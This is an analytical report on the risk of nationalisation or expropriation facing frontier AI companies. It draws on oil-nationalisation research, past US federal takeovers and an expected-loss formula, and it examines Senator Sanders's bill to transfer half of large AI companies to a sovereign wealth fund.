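# Nationalisation and expropriation risk for frontier AI companies

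## What nationalisation and expropriation mean, and which AI companies are exposed

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, with or without payment. Governments of the left and right have nationalised railways, banks, oil fields and telephone networks. France took the car-maker Renault in 1945 because its owners had collaborated with the Nazi occupiers. More often, a government has wanted an industry's profits or thought the industry too important to the country's strength to leave in private hands. Profit and national strength are also why people now talk of nationalising the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. These companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

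Expropriation is broader than nationalisation and covers any taking of private property by a state, including partial takings and takings without full payment. A forced transfer of a tenth of a company's shares is therefore an expropriation, even though the company stays in private hands. Limiting the word to takings without payment, as some writers do, would leave out most of what could happen in the United States, where the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes.

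A windfall is profit far above what investors needed to expect in order to invest. If an oil company would have drilled a well in the hope of earning $1 billion, and the well earns $10 billion because the oil price has jumped, most of the $10 billion is windfall. Windfalls are hard to identify because nobody can observe what investors would have settled for. Much of the argument over public claims on AI starts with this problem. People who favour such claims think the owners would have invested for smaller gains, while opponents think large gains are needed to make up for all the ventures that failed.

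Soft nationalisation is state control of a company's decisions through contracts, licences, export rules or small shareholdings, while the company stays privately owned. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would call this simply nationalisation. Kalash thinks an outright seizure of OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, dependence on public purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes, and so has already begun for AI. This is a convincing account of how nationalisation starts, but using one word for both soft control and outright seizure makes the risk hard to judge. In any given year, a government is almost certain to attach some condition to an AI company's contracts, while a transfer of ownership may never happen. Investors and legislators need to know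 which of the two a forecast is about.

### The range of state control

State control comes in degrees. From the mildest to the most severe, going by how much ownership and decision-making passes to the state, the steps are these:

1. Regulation: the state makes rules for how companies may build or sell a product, and leaves their ownership alone.
2. Special taxes: the state takes a share of the profits or the wealth of one industry, on top of what every company pays.
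3. Conditions on contracts: public agencies buy only from companies that accept their terms, for instance on how the armed forces may use a model.
4. Small shareholdings: the state acquires a minority stake, with or without votes, as the US government has done at the chipmaker Intel.
5. Compelled service: the state orders a company to do certain work or to serve certain customers first, as the president can under the Defense Production Act, the US law of 1950 on national defence orders.
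6. Temporary possession: officials run the company for a time, usually in a war or an emergency, and then hand it back.
7. Full ownership: the state acquires the company, or enough of it to run it, for good.

The order is rough, and later steps do not necessarily cost the owners more. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports, from the company's prospectus, that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic restored them only after the department lifted the restrictions. This was regulation, the first step on the list, whereas a passive public shareholding of a few per cent, three steps further up, would not have interrupted service. Kalash similarly argues that a small stake given up early may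 cost an AI company less than punitive regulation or an antitrust case later. Kalash also raises a concern for the public, that a state that owns part of a company may grow reluctant to investigate it.

A government can take control of a company without taking all of its shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government about $200 million, while taking 51% would cost $102 million and give it the same power to appoint and dismiss the directors. Control of many technology companies might cost even less, because voting power isn't proportional to stock ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and controls 61% of its votes. A non-profit with 26% of OpenAI's stock appoints the company's whole board. At Anthropic, two special shares with no claim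 on the company's value together carry the power to elect every director. A trust controls one, and a company belonging to the founders owns the other.

Porcaro suggests that a government could seize just those two shares, for much less than Anthropic is worth. The idea is untested, and Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical, shareholders would sue and engineers could leave. Even so, the idea shows that a company's exposure depends partly on its founding documents, and that an arrangement meant to protect the founders' control from outside investors may make that control easier for a government to take.

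### OpenAI and Anthropic

AI is the whole business for two of the frontier AI companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closed the first $11 billion of a new funding round on 6 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion but scaled back when AI shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The new valuation is still 47% above the $852 billion of its previous round, in March. Such valuations are weaker evidence than a stock-market price because they come from a few investors buying a small stake.

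OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion, up by about half on the second quarter, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to documents shown to investors and reported by Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share awards to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. In 2025 the company took in $13 billion and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

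OpenAI is also not close to making a profit. Its annualised revenue, a projection of a full year's sales from recent ones, was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) adds that OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and about $750 billion of commitments to buy computing capacity by the end of the decade. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, which makes a taxable profit before 2028 unlikely.

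Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first specialist AI developer to list on a stock exchange. It sold shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion counting only issued shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Additional shares and a private placement brought the total raised to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On 4 December the shares closed at $126, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). That figure seems to count only issued shares, so it should be compared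 with the $1.1 trillion. Including options and restricted stock, the same price implies roughly $2.3 trillion.

Anthropic is much nearer to breaking even than OpenAI. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the $7 billion gap between their revenues is approximate.

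Anthropic's headline loss looks far worse, at $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of it has little to do with running the business. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it had promised, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes of this kind.

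### Where the windfall is

So far, any AI windfall at these two companies has come as a rise in the value of their shares and hardly at all as profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and six co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the November sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about 150 times Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter. Investors raised their valuation of OpenAI by some $400 billion between March and November, while the company made adjusted operating losses of $21 billion in the two full quarters in between.

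A special tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI today and almost nothing from Anthropic. It would continue to raise little for some time after a company stopped making losses, because US tax law lets companies deduct past losses from later profits, within limits. A tax on the value of shares, or a transfer of shares to the state, would capture gains in the companies' value immediately. This difference affects every proposal aimed at AI companies' wealth, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill.

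The value of seized shares could change quickly. Anthropic's stock touched $73.85 on 25 November and $128.27 nine days later, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A state could sell its shares only for what later buyers would pay, and a forced transfer might itself lower the price. Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, nearly all on computing capacity, with some $70 billion due within twelve months. Its annualised revenue at the end of October was $81 billion. If a government took over the company by acquiring its shares, the company would still owe that money. Today's gains will prove a windfall only if sales grow fast enough to cover such commitments, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

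### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google's parent company, Alphabet, by contrast, makes very large profits. A profits tax would therefore raise money, but it would be hard to decide how much of the profit comes from AI. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet took in $127.6 billion, including $82 billion from advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business, which rents out computing and AI services. Its net profit for the first nine months was $200.9 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that AI-written answers in search results and business demand for AI both helped the quarter's growth, so some of the AI income is counted as advertising income. Alphabet's profit also depends partly on other companies' share prices. Its third-quarter net profit fell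 25% from a year earlier, mainly because of a loss on its investment in SpaceX.

Like Google, Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and it uses AI throughout its social networks. Fully nationalising either company would be a much bigger undertaking than nationalising OpenAI or Anthropic, because the government would also own Google Search or Facebook and Instagram, which would raise concerns about speech and privacy. A government that wanted only their AI would have reason to compel service or take particular assets instead of the whole company.

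SpaceX makes rockets and satellites, but its AI division brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.58 billion third-quarter revenue, or just over half, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026), which puts the company's net profit at $4.4 billion. The AI revenue comes mainly from renting out data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, and much less from SpaceX's own Grok models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) reports that the AI division also became profitable that quarter. Even without taking any model, a government could take the buildings and chips on which rival companies' models run. An order giving the state priority use of those data centres would also affect Anthropic.

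### Wealth, military value, or both

A government may target a company for its wealth, its military usefulness, or both, and the two motives lead to different demands. A government that wants wealth will seek money or shares, and the company can partly satisfy it with a payment or a non-voting stake while still making its own decisions. A government that wants military value will seek the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), the engineers, the computers and the final say over who may use the model and for what, none of which a non-voting stake provides.

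Military value also has little to do with military sales. Anthropic says in its prospectus that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue. Yet it had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 that ended with the Department of Defense designating it a supply-chain risk. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention, since the state will take an interest in anything powerful enough to frighten people.

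OpenAI and Anthropic face both motives, which tend to grow together because a more capable model raises the company's share price and is more useful to an army. Alphabet has by far the largest profits to tax. SpaceX was already important to the US government for its launches before it owned an AI laboratory.

The rest of this report covers how likely nationalisation or expropriation is and what a company or legislator can do about it. It begins with oil and mining, whose history is the best guide to when and how often governments seize profitable companies. It then covers the claims people are now making on AI companies' wealth and military value, followed by what US law would let the government take and what it would have to pay. American arms makers faced the same two pressures for decades and stayed private. Their experience is the natural test for AI companies' current lobbying, election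 spending and hiring, so the report examines how they stayed private and whether their methods were the reason. The remaining options are to spread sites and shares widely, or to give the public a share before a government takes one. Each has drawbacks for the public as well as benefits for the company.

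## Why governments seize profitable companies, and how to estimate the chance

The longest record of governments seizing profitable companies is in oil and mining. The best-known explanation is the obsolescing bargain, which the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Vernon argued that a company loses bargaining power with a government once it has sunk money into assets that it cannot move or resell for close to what they cost.

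### How a bargain obsolesces

Before a foreign mining company invests, it can still take its money to another country, and it knows how to extract ore that the government cannot reach alone, so the government offers good terms, such as low taxes. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how the company loses this advantage once it has built the mine and can no longer threaten to go elsewhere. The longer it stays, the less the government thinks it is getting in return for the profits that leave the country, especially if the mine earns far more than either side expected. Local people learn the work, and local companies appear that could replace the foreign one. The government then demands higher taxes or a shareholding, and in some cases takes the whole mine.

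Chile's nationalisation of its copper mines in 1971 fits this account and gives some evidence about what a company can do to protect itself. The American mining company Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and received nothing at the time. Both companies lost their mines, so Kennecott's alliances seem to have affected its compensation but not the seizure itself. Two companies are too few to prove this, but the point matters for the estimate at the end of this section, where compensation makes more difference than any other factor.

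Vernon's theory fitted the early 1970s well but the following decades badly. Almost every country stopped nationalising foreign companies within about five years of the mid-1970s, and there were very few cases in the 1980s. Foreign mines and factories were no easier to move than before, so if bargaining power passed to governments simply with time, the seizures should have continued.

The theory also did poorly outside mining and oil. According to Eden and colleagues, Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers kept their bargaining power, particularly in high-technology industries, because governments wanted the next product as well as the existing factory. A study of foreign car-makers in Mexico found that the government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the market. The companies became harder to pressure once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

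Investment treaties are another reason for the fall in seizures. They define unlawful expropriation, and can let an investor who wins a claim seize property that the state holds abroad. The economists Stroebel and van Benthem reported on the economics site VoxEU that oil companies' contracts gave them more of the price risk in countries with more treaties. A company that takes on this risk keeps more of the gain when prices rise, which is worth having only if it trusts the government not to seize the field in a boom. The effect was small, and the evidence is indirect because it concerns contracts rather than seizures.

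In the newest study, *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026) suggest that the wave of seizures had a different cause from the one Vernon gave. They point out that the United States, Britain and France sharply reduced their use of force on behalf of their companies in the late 1960s, just before the wave began. In the study's data on 7,450 oil and gas fields, companies from those three states then began to delay production in countries with weak institutions, by about three years on average, while companies from other rich countries did not. The delay gave host governments a reason not to seize the companies, because more of the money was still to come. Governments' share of the income also rose by 20 percentage points, which left them better off despite the delay.

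This implies that a company without outside protection can keep its property if the government expects to gain more from the company's future work than from taking what it already has. The company loses this advantage when it has little left to offer.

### Why a government seizes when taxing would pay better

Vernon's theory doesn't explain why a government would seize an oil field that a private company runs better than the state would. The government should do best by leaving the company in place and taxing it heavily. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, built a model to explain these seizures. Their earlier Russian version, Гуриев, Колотилин and Сонин (2008), *Цены на нефть и риск национализации*, gives the workings.

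The model has two players, a government and a foreign oil company. Each year, the oil price becomes known, and then the government decides whether to seize the field. If it does not, the company sells the oil, decides whether to pay its taxes, and invests for the following year. The price moves at random around a stable average, so a high price this year does not mean a high price next year.

By seizing, the government gets the whole of this year's revenue, and it also gets whatever it can earn by running the field from then on. In exchange it gives up all future taxes from the company. Those taxes are worth more than the state's own earnings would be, because the state has to spend more to produce the same oil. The government also bears a direct cost, which stands for court cases, broken treaties, sanctions and similar trouble. The government gains from a seizure if

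p × Q > C + (R − S) ÷ (1 − d)

where p is this year's price, Q is the amount of oil produced, C is the direct cost, R is the yearly tax, S is what the state would earn each year by running the field, and d is the value today of a dollar received next year.

Suppose an oil field normally brings in $10 billion a year and the company pays $5 billion of it in tax. The government could clear only $4 billion a year by running the field itself, so a seizure would cost it $1 billion every year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, those losses are worth $10 billion. With a direct cost of $5 billion, the government gains from a seizure only if this year's revenue is above $15 billion. In a normal year it leaves the field alone. If the oil price doubles, revenue is $20 billion and the government gains $5 billion by seizing the field. The company loses $20 billion, so the seizure destroys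 $15 billion of value.

Both sides would be better off if the government took a large extra tax in the boom year and left the company in place. The model rules this out because, as Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin (2007) explain in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, the government cannot commit to leaving the company alone and the company cannot commit to paying high taxes. A company that has just sold $20 billion of oil can refuse to pay, keep the money and lose the field. It will pay only if keeping the field is worth more than the tax, and the field's value depends on future prices, not this year's. The government therefore cannot collect more tax in a boom than in an ordinary year, and can get the extra money only by seizing the company.

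The government's promise is weak for a different reason, which the economists explain in their VoxEU summary. A government is both a party to the contract and the authority that enforces it, so only its own interest in future taxes, and the courts and legislators who hold it to that interest, can stop it from breaking its word. The company foresees this risk and invests less from the start. The public therefore loses output and tax revenue even where no seizure ever happens.

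In the model, seizures never happen if prices do not swing too far, the courts make seizure costly, the government cares enough about the future, and the state would run the field badly enough. The model's least realistic assumption is that the company is free to leave with the money. A government with an effective tax authority can collect an extra tax in a boom, and the economists expect countries with strong institutions to do that instead of seizing the field.

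Schwartz and Trolle, in *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts*, treat the same decision as a financial option. The government can take an oil field at any time, but production then becomes less efficient, the government owes some compensation, and investors lose confidence. Options are generally worth more when prices swing more widely, and a government pays nothing to hold this one, so several years without a seizure don't show that it has given up the idea. Compensation matters so much in the model because a government that must pay the full value of what it takes has no financial reason to take it.

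### What the oil record shows

Guriev and colleagues tested the model on oil nationalisations worldwide from 1960 to 2006. Seizures were more likely when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak, and this held when they compared each country only with itself at other times.

The 2008 version estimates the size of the effects using data from 1955 to 2003. Guriev and colleagues counted 98 seizures of foreign-owned oil companies in 40 countries, including formal nationalisations, takeovers without legal authority, forced sales, and forced contract changes that transferred ownership. They measured institutions with two scores from Polity IV, a database of political systems. One rates limits on the chief executive's power from 1 to 7, and the other rates democracy from 0 to 10. For oil prices, they used the difference between the actual price and the price predicted from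 its past trend.

The estimates imply that the odds of a seizure were nearly four times as high when the price was double the predicted level. Each extra point on either the executive scale or the democracy scale reduced the odds by about a fifth. Seizures happened in only 91 of the 5,064 country-years in the sample, or 1.8%, so a price at double the predicted level would raise the average chance to about 6% a year.

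The finding on prices is stronger than the finding on institutions. When the economists compared countries and allowed for income and literacy, the link between institutions and the number of seizures disappeared. The price finding also has a weakness, because 74 of the 96 seizures that the study lists by date took place in the 1970s. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 may have caused both the high prices and some of the seizures. The economists reply that governments that only wanted higher prices could have raised taxes.

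Only four of the 96 oil company seizures came after 1979, although oil still cost about $50 a barrel in 1985 (in 2005 dollars), more than in the years from 1974 to 1978. High prices alone were therefore not enough to cause seizures. Seizures probably became rare mainly because the governments most inclined to seize oil companies had already done so.

*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) reached similar results with a different measure, the founding of a national oil company with majority state ownership. This can normally happen only once per country, which makes it more useful for estimating a yearly chance. Across 62 oil producers from 1945 to 2005, the chance was about 1% a year at average oil prices and about 4% at very high prices. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy reduced it from 3% to less than 1%. Nationalisation was also more likely in the year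 after other countries had nationalised, which Mahdavi attributes to a lower risk of retaliation once another country has acted.

Mahdavi also found, with weaker evidence, that governments nationalise when they think profits are split unfairly. Britain took much more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran did, and Iran nationalised in 1951, when the oil price was low. American companies and the Saudi government shared profits almost equally in the same period, and Saudi Arabia did not begin to nationalise until 1974. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it suggests that giving the public an early and visible share of profits lowers the risk.

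Mahdavi's model estimated that the yearly probability of the United States nationalising its oil industry peaked at 10% in 1974. The US government did not do so then or later. In 1980, Congress responded to high oil prices with a special tax on domestic crude oil. One country's history cannot refute a probability of 10%, but Guriev and colleagues would expect this response from a country with strong courts and a working tax authority.

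### Applying the theory to AI companies

Frontier AI companies have less sunk investment than their spending suggests. Data centres cannot be moved, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, so others own many of the buildings. The chips lose their value within a few years, and a government that seized them would soon have to replace them. The two companies have not yet spent most of the money they have committed to computing, so they can threaten to spend it elsewhere or not at all. By Vernon's reasoning, the companies would be most exposed to seizure after this building boom, when the data centres exist and fewer new ones are planned.

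AI companies also have some protection because they keep releasing new models. Competitors may overtake a seized company's model within months, whereas a seized oil field still has its oil. This gives the government a reason to wait for the next model, just as delayed production gave host governments a reason to wait. The protection would weaken if progress slowed. It is also weaker if several companies make equally good models, because the government could then damage one of them and still buy from the others.

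High share values tempt a government less than high oil prices do, because in the model the temptation comes from money that is available immediately. OpenAI has no such money, and any owner would have to cover its losses. Anthropic's market value is an estimate of profits it may earn if its staff continue to work well, and a seizure might lower that value. The temptation would grow if the companies began to make very large profits. Alphabet already makes such profits, but the United States can tax them without taking the company.

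Dependence on skilled staff should make seizure less attractive, because the state is likely to get less out of the company's assets if those staff leave. An AI company's model weights would remain, as oil remains in the ground when engineers leave, but improving them takes researchers whom other companies are eager to hire. It is uncertain how many would leave after a seizure.

Strong courts raise the direct cost of a seizure. The United States was near the top of both Polity scales in the years the oil study covers, and its Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. The protection is weaker against measures that don't change who owns a company. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's export restrictions stopped Anthropic from offering two models.

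The comparison with oil fails in several places. Almost all the seizures in the data were of foreign-owned companies in countries with weak institutions, whereas the frontier AI companies are American and the government most likely to seize them is their own. American owners have advantages that foreign ones lacked. They can vote and lobby, and millions of savers hold shares in the listed companies through pension funds. But they have no other government to appeal to, and foreign allies like Kennecott's would not be much use against Washington. American shareholders also cannot use investment treaties against the United States, because those treaties protect foreign investors.

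Oil seizures were also mostly about money, while the motive for seizing an AI company might be military. That motive would undermine the argument that a government does better by taxing, because a tax on Anthropic would not give the Pentagon a say over how the armed forces use Claude. The argument is also weaker for a government that fears the political influence of very rich owners. Guriev and colleagues reject such fears as an explanation for oil seizures, because a government strong enough to seize a company is strong enough to tax it. That is a good answer if the government wants revenue, but if it wants control, the alternatives to seizure are contracts, regulation and compelled service, and the chance of seizure depends on whether those are enough.

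### When the US government has taken over companies

American history is a better guide than oil to what would make the US government act. These are the best-known federal takeovers.

| Year | What the government took over | What triggered it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Most of the country's railways | War: military freight had blocked the lines | The government paid the owners a rent based on their pre-war income and returned the railways in 1920 |
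| 1941–45 | Dozens of factories, mines and transport companies | War, usually combined with a strike or a refusal to obey labour rulings | Officials ran most of them for weeks or months and then handed them back |
| 1976 | Penn Central and other north-eastern railways, merged into Conrail | Insolvency | The government rebuilt the lines and sold its shares in 1987 |
| 2001 | Passenger screening at airports | The attacks of 11 September | A new federal agency hired its own screeners, and the private contractors lost the work |
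| 2008–09 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgage finance), and majority stakes in AIG (insurance) and General Motors | Insolvency, or the threat of it, in the financial crisis | The government sold its AIG and General Motors shares by the end of 2013 but kept control of the mortgage companies |

None of these takeovers followed high profits. Insolvency caused two, war or strikes caused two, and the one in 2001 followed a security failure. The federal government also took control of the telephone network during wartime, in 1918, and President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War and on the eve of a strike, though the Supreme Court overturned the seizure. The US government has generally acquired companies when they were cheap or had stopped supplying something it needed, whereas the oil states seized companies when they were most valuable.

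Two cases weaken the pattern. In 1939 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, and local public utilities bought the private Tennessee Electric Power Company for $78.6 million. The takeover was a matter of policy, as the company was solvent. It could not compete with cheap federal electricity and had failed to stop it in court. The other case is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government took control of because they were insolvent. In 2012, when the two companies were returning to profit and the government had a reason to keep taking money from them, the Treasury changed the terms of their rescue so that it received nearly all their profits.

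This pattern suggests that a government is more likely to seize an AI company in an emergency, or when the company is failing, than when it is profitable. If OpenAI could no longer raise the money to cover its losses, the US government might rescue it and take a stake, as it did with AIG. In a war, the likely trigger would be a company refusing to supply what the armed forces want. In 1944 the US government seized the retailer Montgomery Ward, and soldiers carried its chairman out of his office, after the company refused to obey the wartime labour board.

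### Estimating the expected loss

The yearly seizure probability, h, is the chance that a seizure happens in a given year if none has happened before. The chance of getting through one year without a seizure is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The probability P of a seizure at some point in the period is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The owners' expected loss, as a fraction of the company's value, is

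expected loss = P × share taken × part not compensated

If h is 1% and the period is ten years, P is 9.6%. If the government takes half of the company and pays nothing, the expected loss is half of P, or 4.8% of the company's value. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's valuation in November 2026, that is about $60 billion. The table gives the result for other inputs.

| Yearly probability | Chance over ten years | Loss if half is taken without payment | Loss if half is taken at half its value | Loss if half is taken at full value |
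|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.0% | $18 billion | $9 billion | near zero |
| 1% | 9.6% | $60 billion | $30 billion | near zero |
| 3% | 26.3% | $164 billion | $82 billion | near zero |

The inputs of 1% and 3% are illustrative. They are close to the chances Mahdavi found for an oil producer at average and very high prices, but they don't measure the risk to an American AI company. For an outright taking of half a company without payment, even 1% is probably too high, because the government has no record of doing this to an American company in peacetime and the courts would probably order payment. For a small public stake acquired on agreed terms, as at Intel, 1% is probably too low. Anyone using the formula should estimate each kind of taking separately and add the results.

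The last column shows why compensation matters more than the other inputs. Tripling the yearly probability of seizure nearly triples the loss, but full compensation removes nearly all of it, however likely seizure is. Owners would still bear the cost of delay, legal fees, and any difference between the court's valuation and their own.

The formula also treats the company's value and the chance of seizure as independent, though in the oil data seizure was more likely when there was more value to take. Suppose OpenAI is equally likely to be worth $2.4 trillion or $100 billion, and the yearly probability of seizure is 1.8% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. The average value is still $1.25 trillion and the average probability 1%, but the expected loss from a seizure of half the company without compensation rises from $60 billion to about $100 billion. A rescue after insolvency has the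 opposite effect, since the owners have little left to lose by then.

The $60 billion is a loss to the owners, but most of it would be a transfer to the public, which people who favour public ownership would count as a gain. In the oil model, the public loses through lower investment before the seizure, worse management after it, and the direct cost of court cases and sanctions. In the oil-field example, which leaves out investment, worse management cost $10 billion and the direct cost was another $5 billion.

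## Claims on the AI companies' wealth

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced a bill that would transfer half of every large AI company in the United States to a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). President Trump has talked about much smaller public stakes, and a few writers want the state to own the companies outright.

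### The case for public ownership

Supporters base the public's claim on how companies build AI models. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* opens by describing AI as a public resource, because its value comes from the books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations of many generations. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, argue that the public is owed compensation because AI companies took its work, often without consent, and the models would be worthless without it.

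This is a good argument for paying the people whose work the companies used, but it supports the bill poorly. People outside the United States wrote much of the training material and would receive nothing. Chipmakers and data-centre owners would lose half their shares, although they trained no models on anyone's writing. The argument also does not justify taking half rather than a tenth.

The second concern is jobs. In October 2025 Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). If companies replace workers with software, some of the money they spent on wages becomes profit for shareholders. A public shareholding would then gain value as more people needed help.

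Job losses so far are much smaller than those warned of. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since its 2024 peak. The same article quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warning executives against blaming AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. Even large losses would not settle who should own the AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts that many people may need long-term income support, but suggests paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

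The strongest argument for ownership is that it would give the public power over the companies. Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the wealth of the eight richest Americans at more than $2.9 trillion, more than the poorest 59% of households own together. A cash tax would reduce such fortunes without giving anyone else a say in how the companies develop AI. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow the technology down by voting at shareholder meetings. Regulation could also slow it down, so the case for ownership depends on whether a public shareholder would do so better than a regulator.

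Other writers want full public ownership. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise the companies if financial markets reject them, while the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants confiscation. A takeover after a market collapse would be much cheaper and would fit the American record of rescuing failing companies.

### How the Sanders bill would work

A company would pay the tax in new shares, issuing enough of them for the Treasury to hold half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, from American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, halving each existing owner's percentage stake. The rule would override any limit on new shares in the company's founding documents.

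Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also tax every later issue of shares, giving the fund one new share for each one that went to an investor or to an employee as pay.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the initial tax, so that the fund and the private owners hold $500 billion each. The company then sells $100 billion of new shares, which raises its value to $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, now worth $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $450 billion, so they have lost $50 billion, or half of the money raised.

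This matters most to companies that depend on investors' money. If OpenAI had to sell shares under the bill to raise the $45 billion it is using up in 2026, its existing private owners would transfer another $22.5 billion to the fund. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, and the debt would make a loss-making company more fragile.

The tax would reach well beyond the frontier AI companies. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic took in about $200 million every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up would lose half its shares on crossing the threshold, and its early investors would know this when deciding whether to invest.

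Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would take half of the new AI company. The two parts could not share directors, lend to each other or form joint ventures. Read literally, the bill would also stop any company with a non-AI business from holding shares in an AI company, so Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. Ninety days is very little time for a split. The telephone company AT&T needed two years to complete the break-up it agreed to in January 1982. Google would be harder to divide than AT&T was, because AI is now part of its search engine and advertising.

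The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, so founders could not keep control through special voting stock. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes would fall to about 30%, and the fund would hold half. Anthropic would seemingly have to issue copies of the two special shares that elect its directors. With half of the votes, the fund could block a proposal that needs a majority, and it would need only a little support from other shareholders to pass one.

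An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast these votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, or work for them for five years after leaving the commission.

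The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, a list that does not include profit. The fund's representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even if doing so hurt the company's finances, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

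### The promised payment

Sanders estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises each American more than $1,000 a year initially, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 each for about 342 million people, before the fund's running costs.

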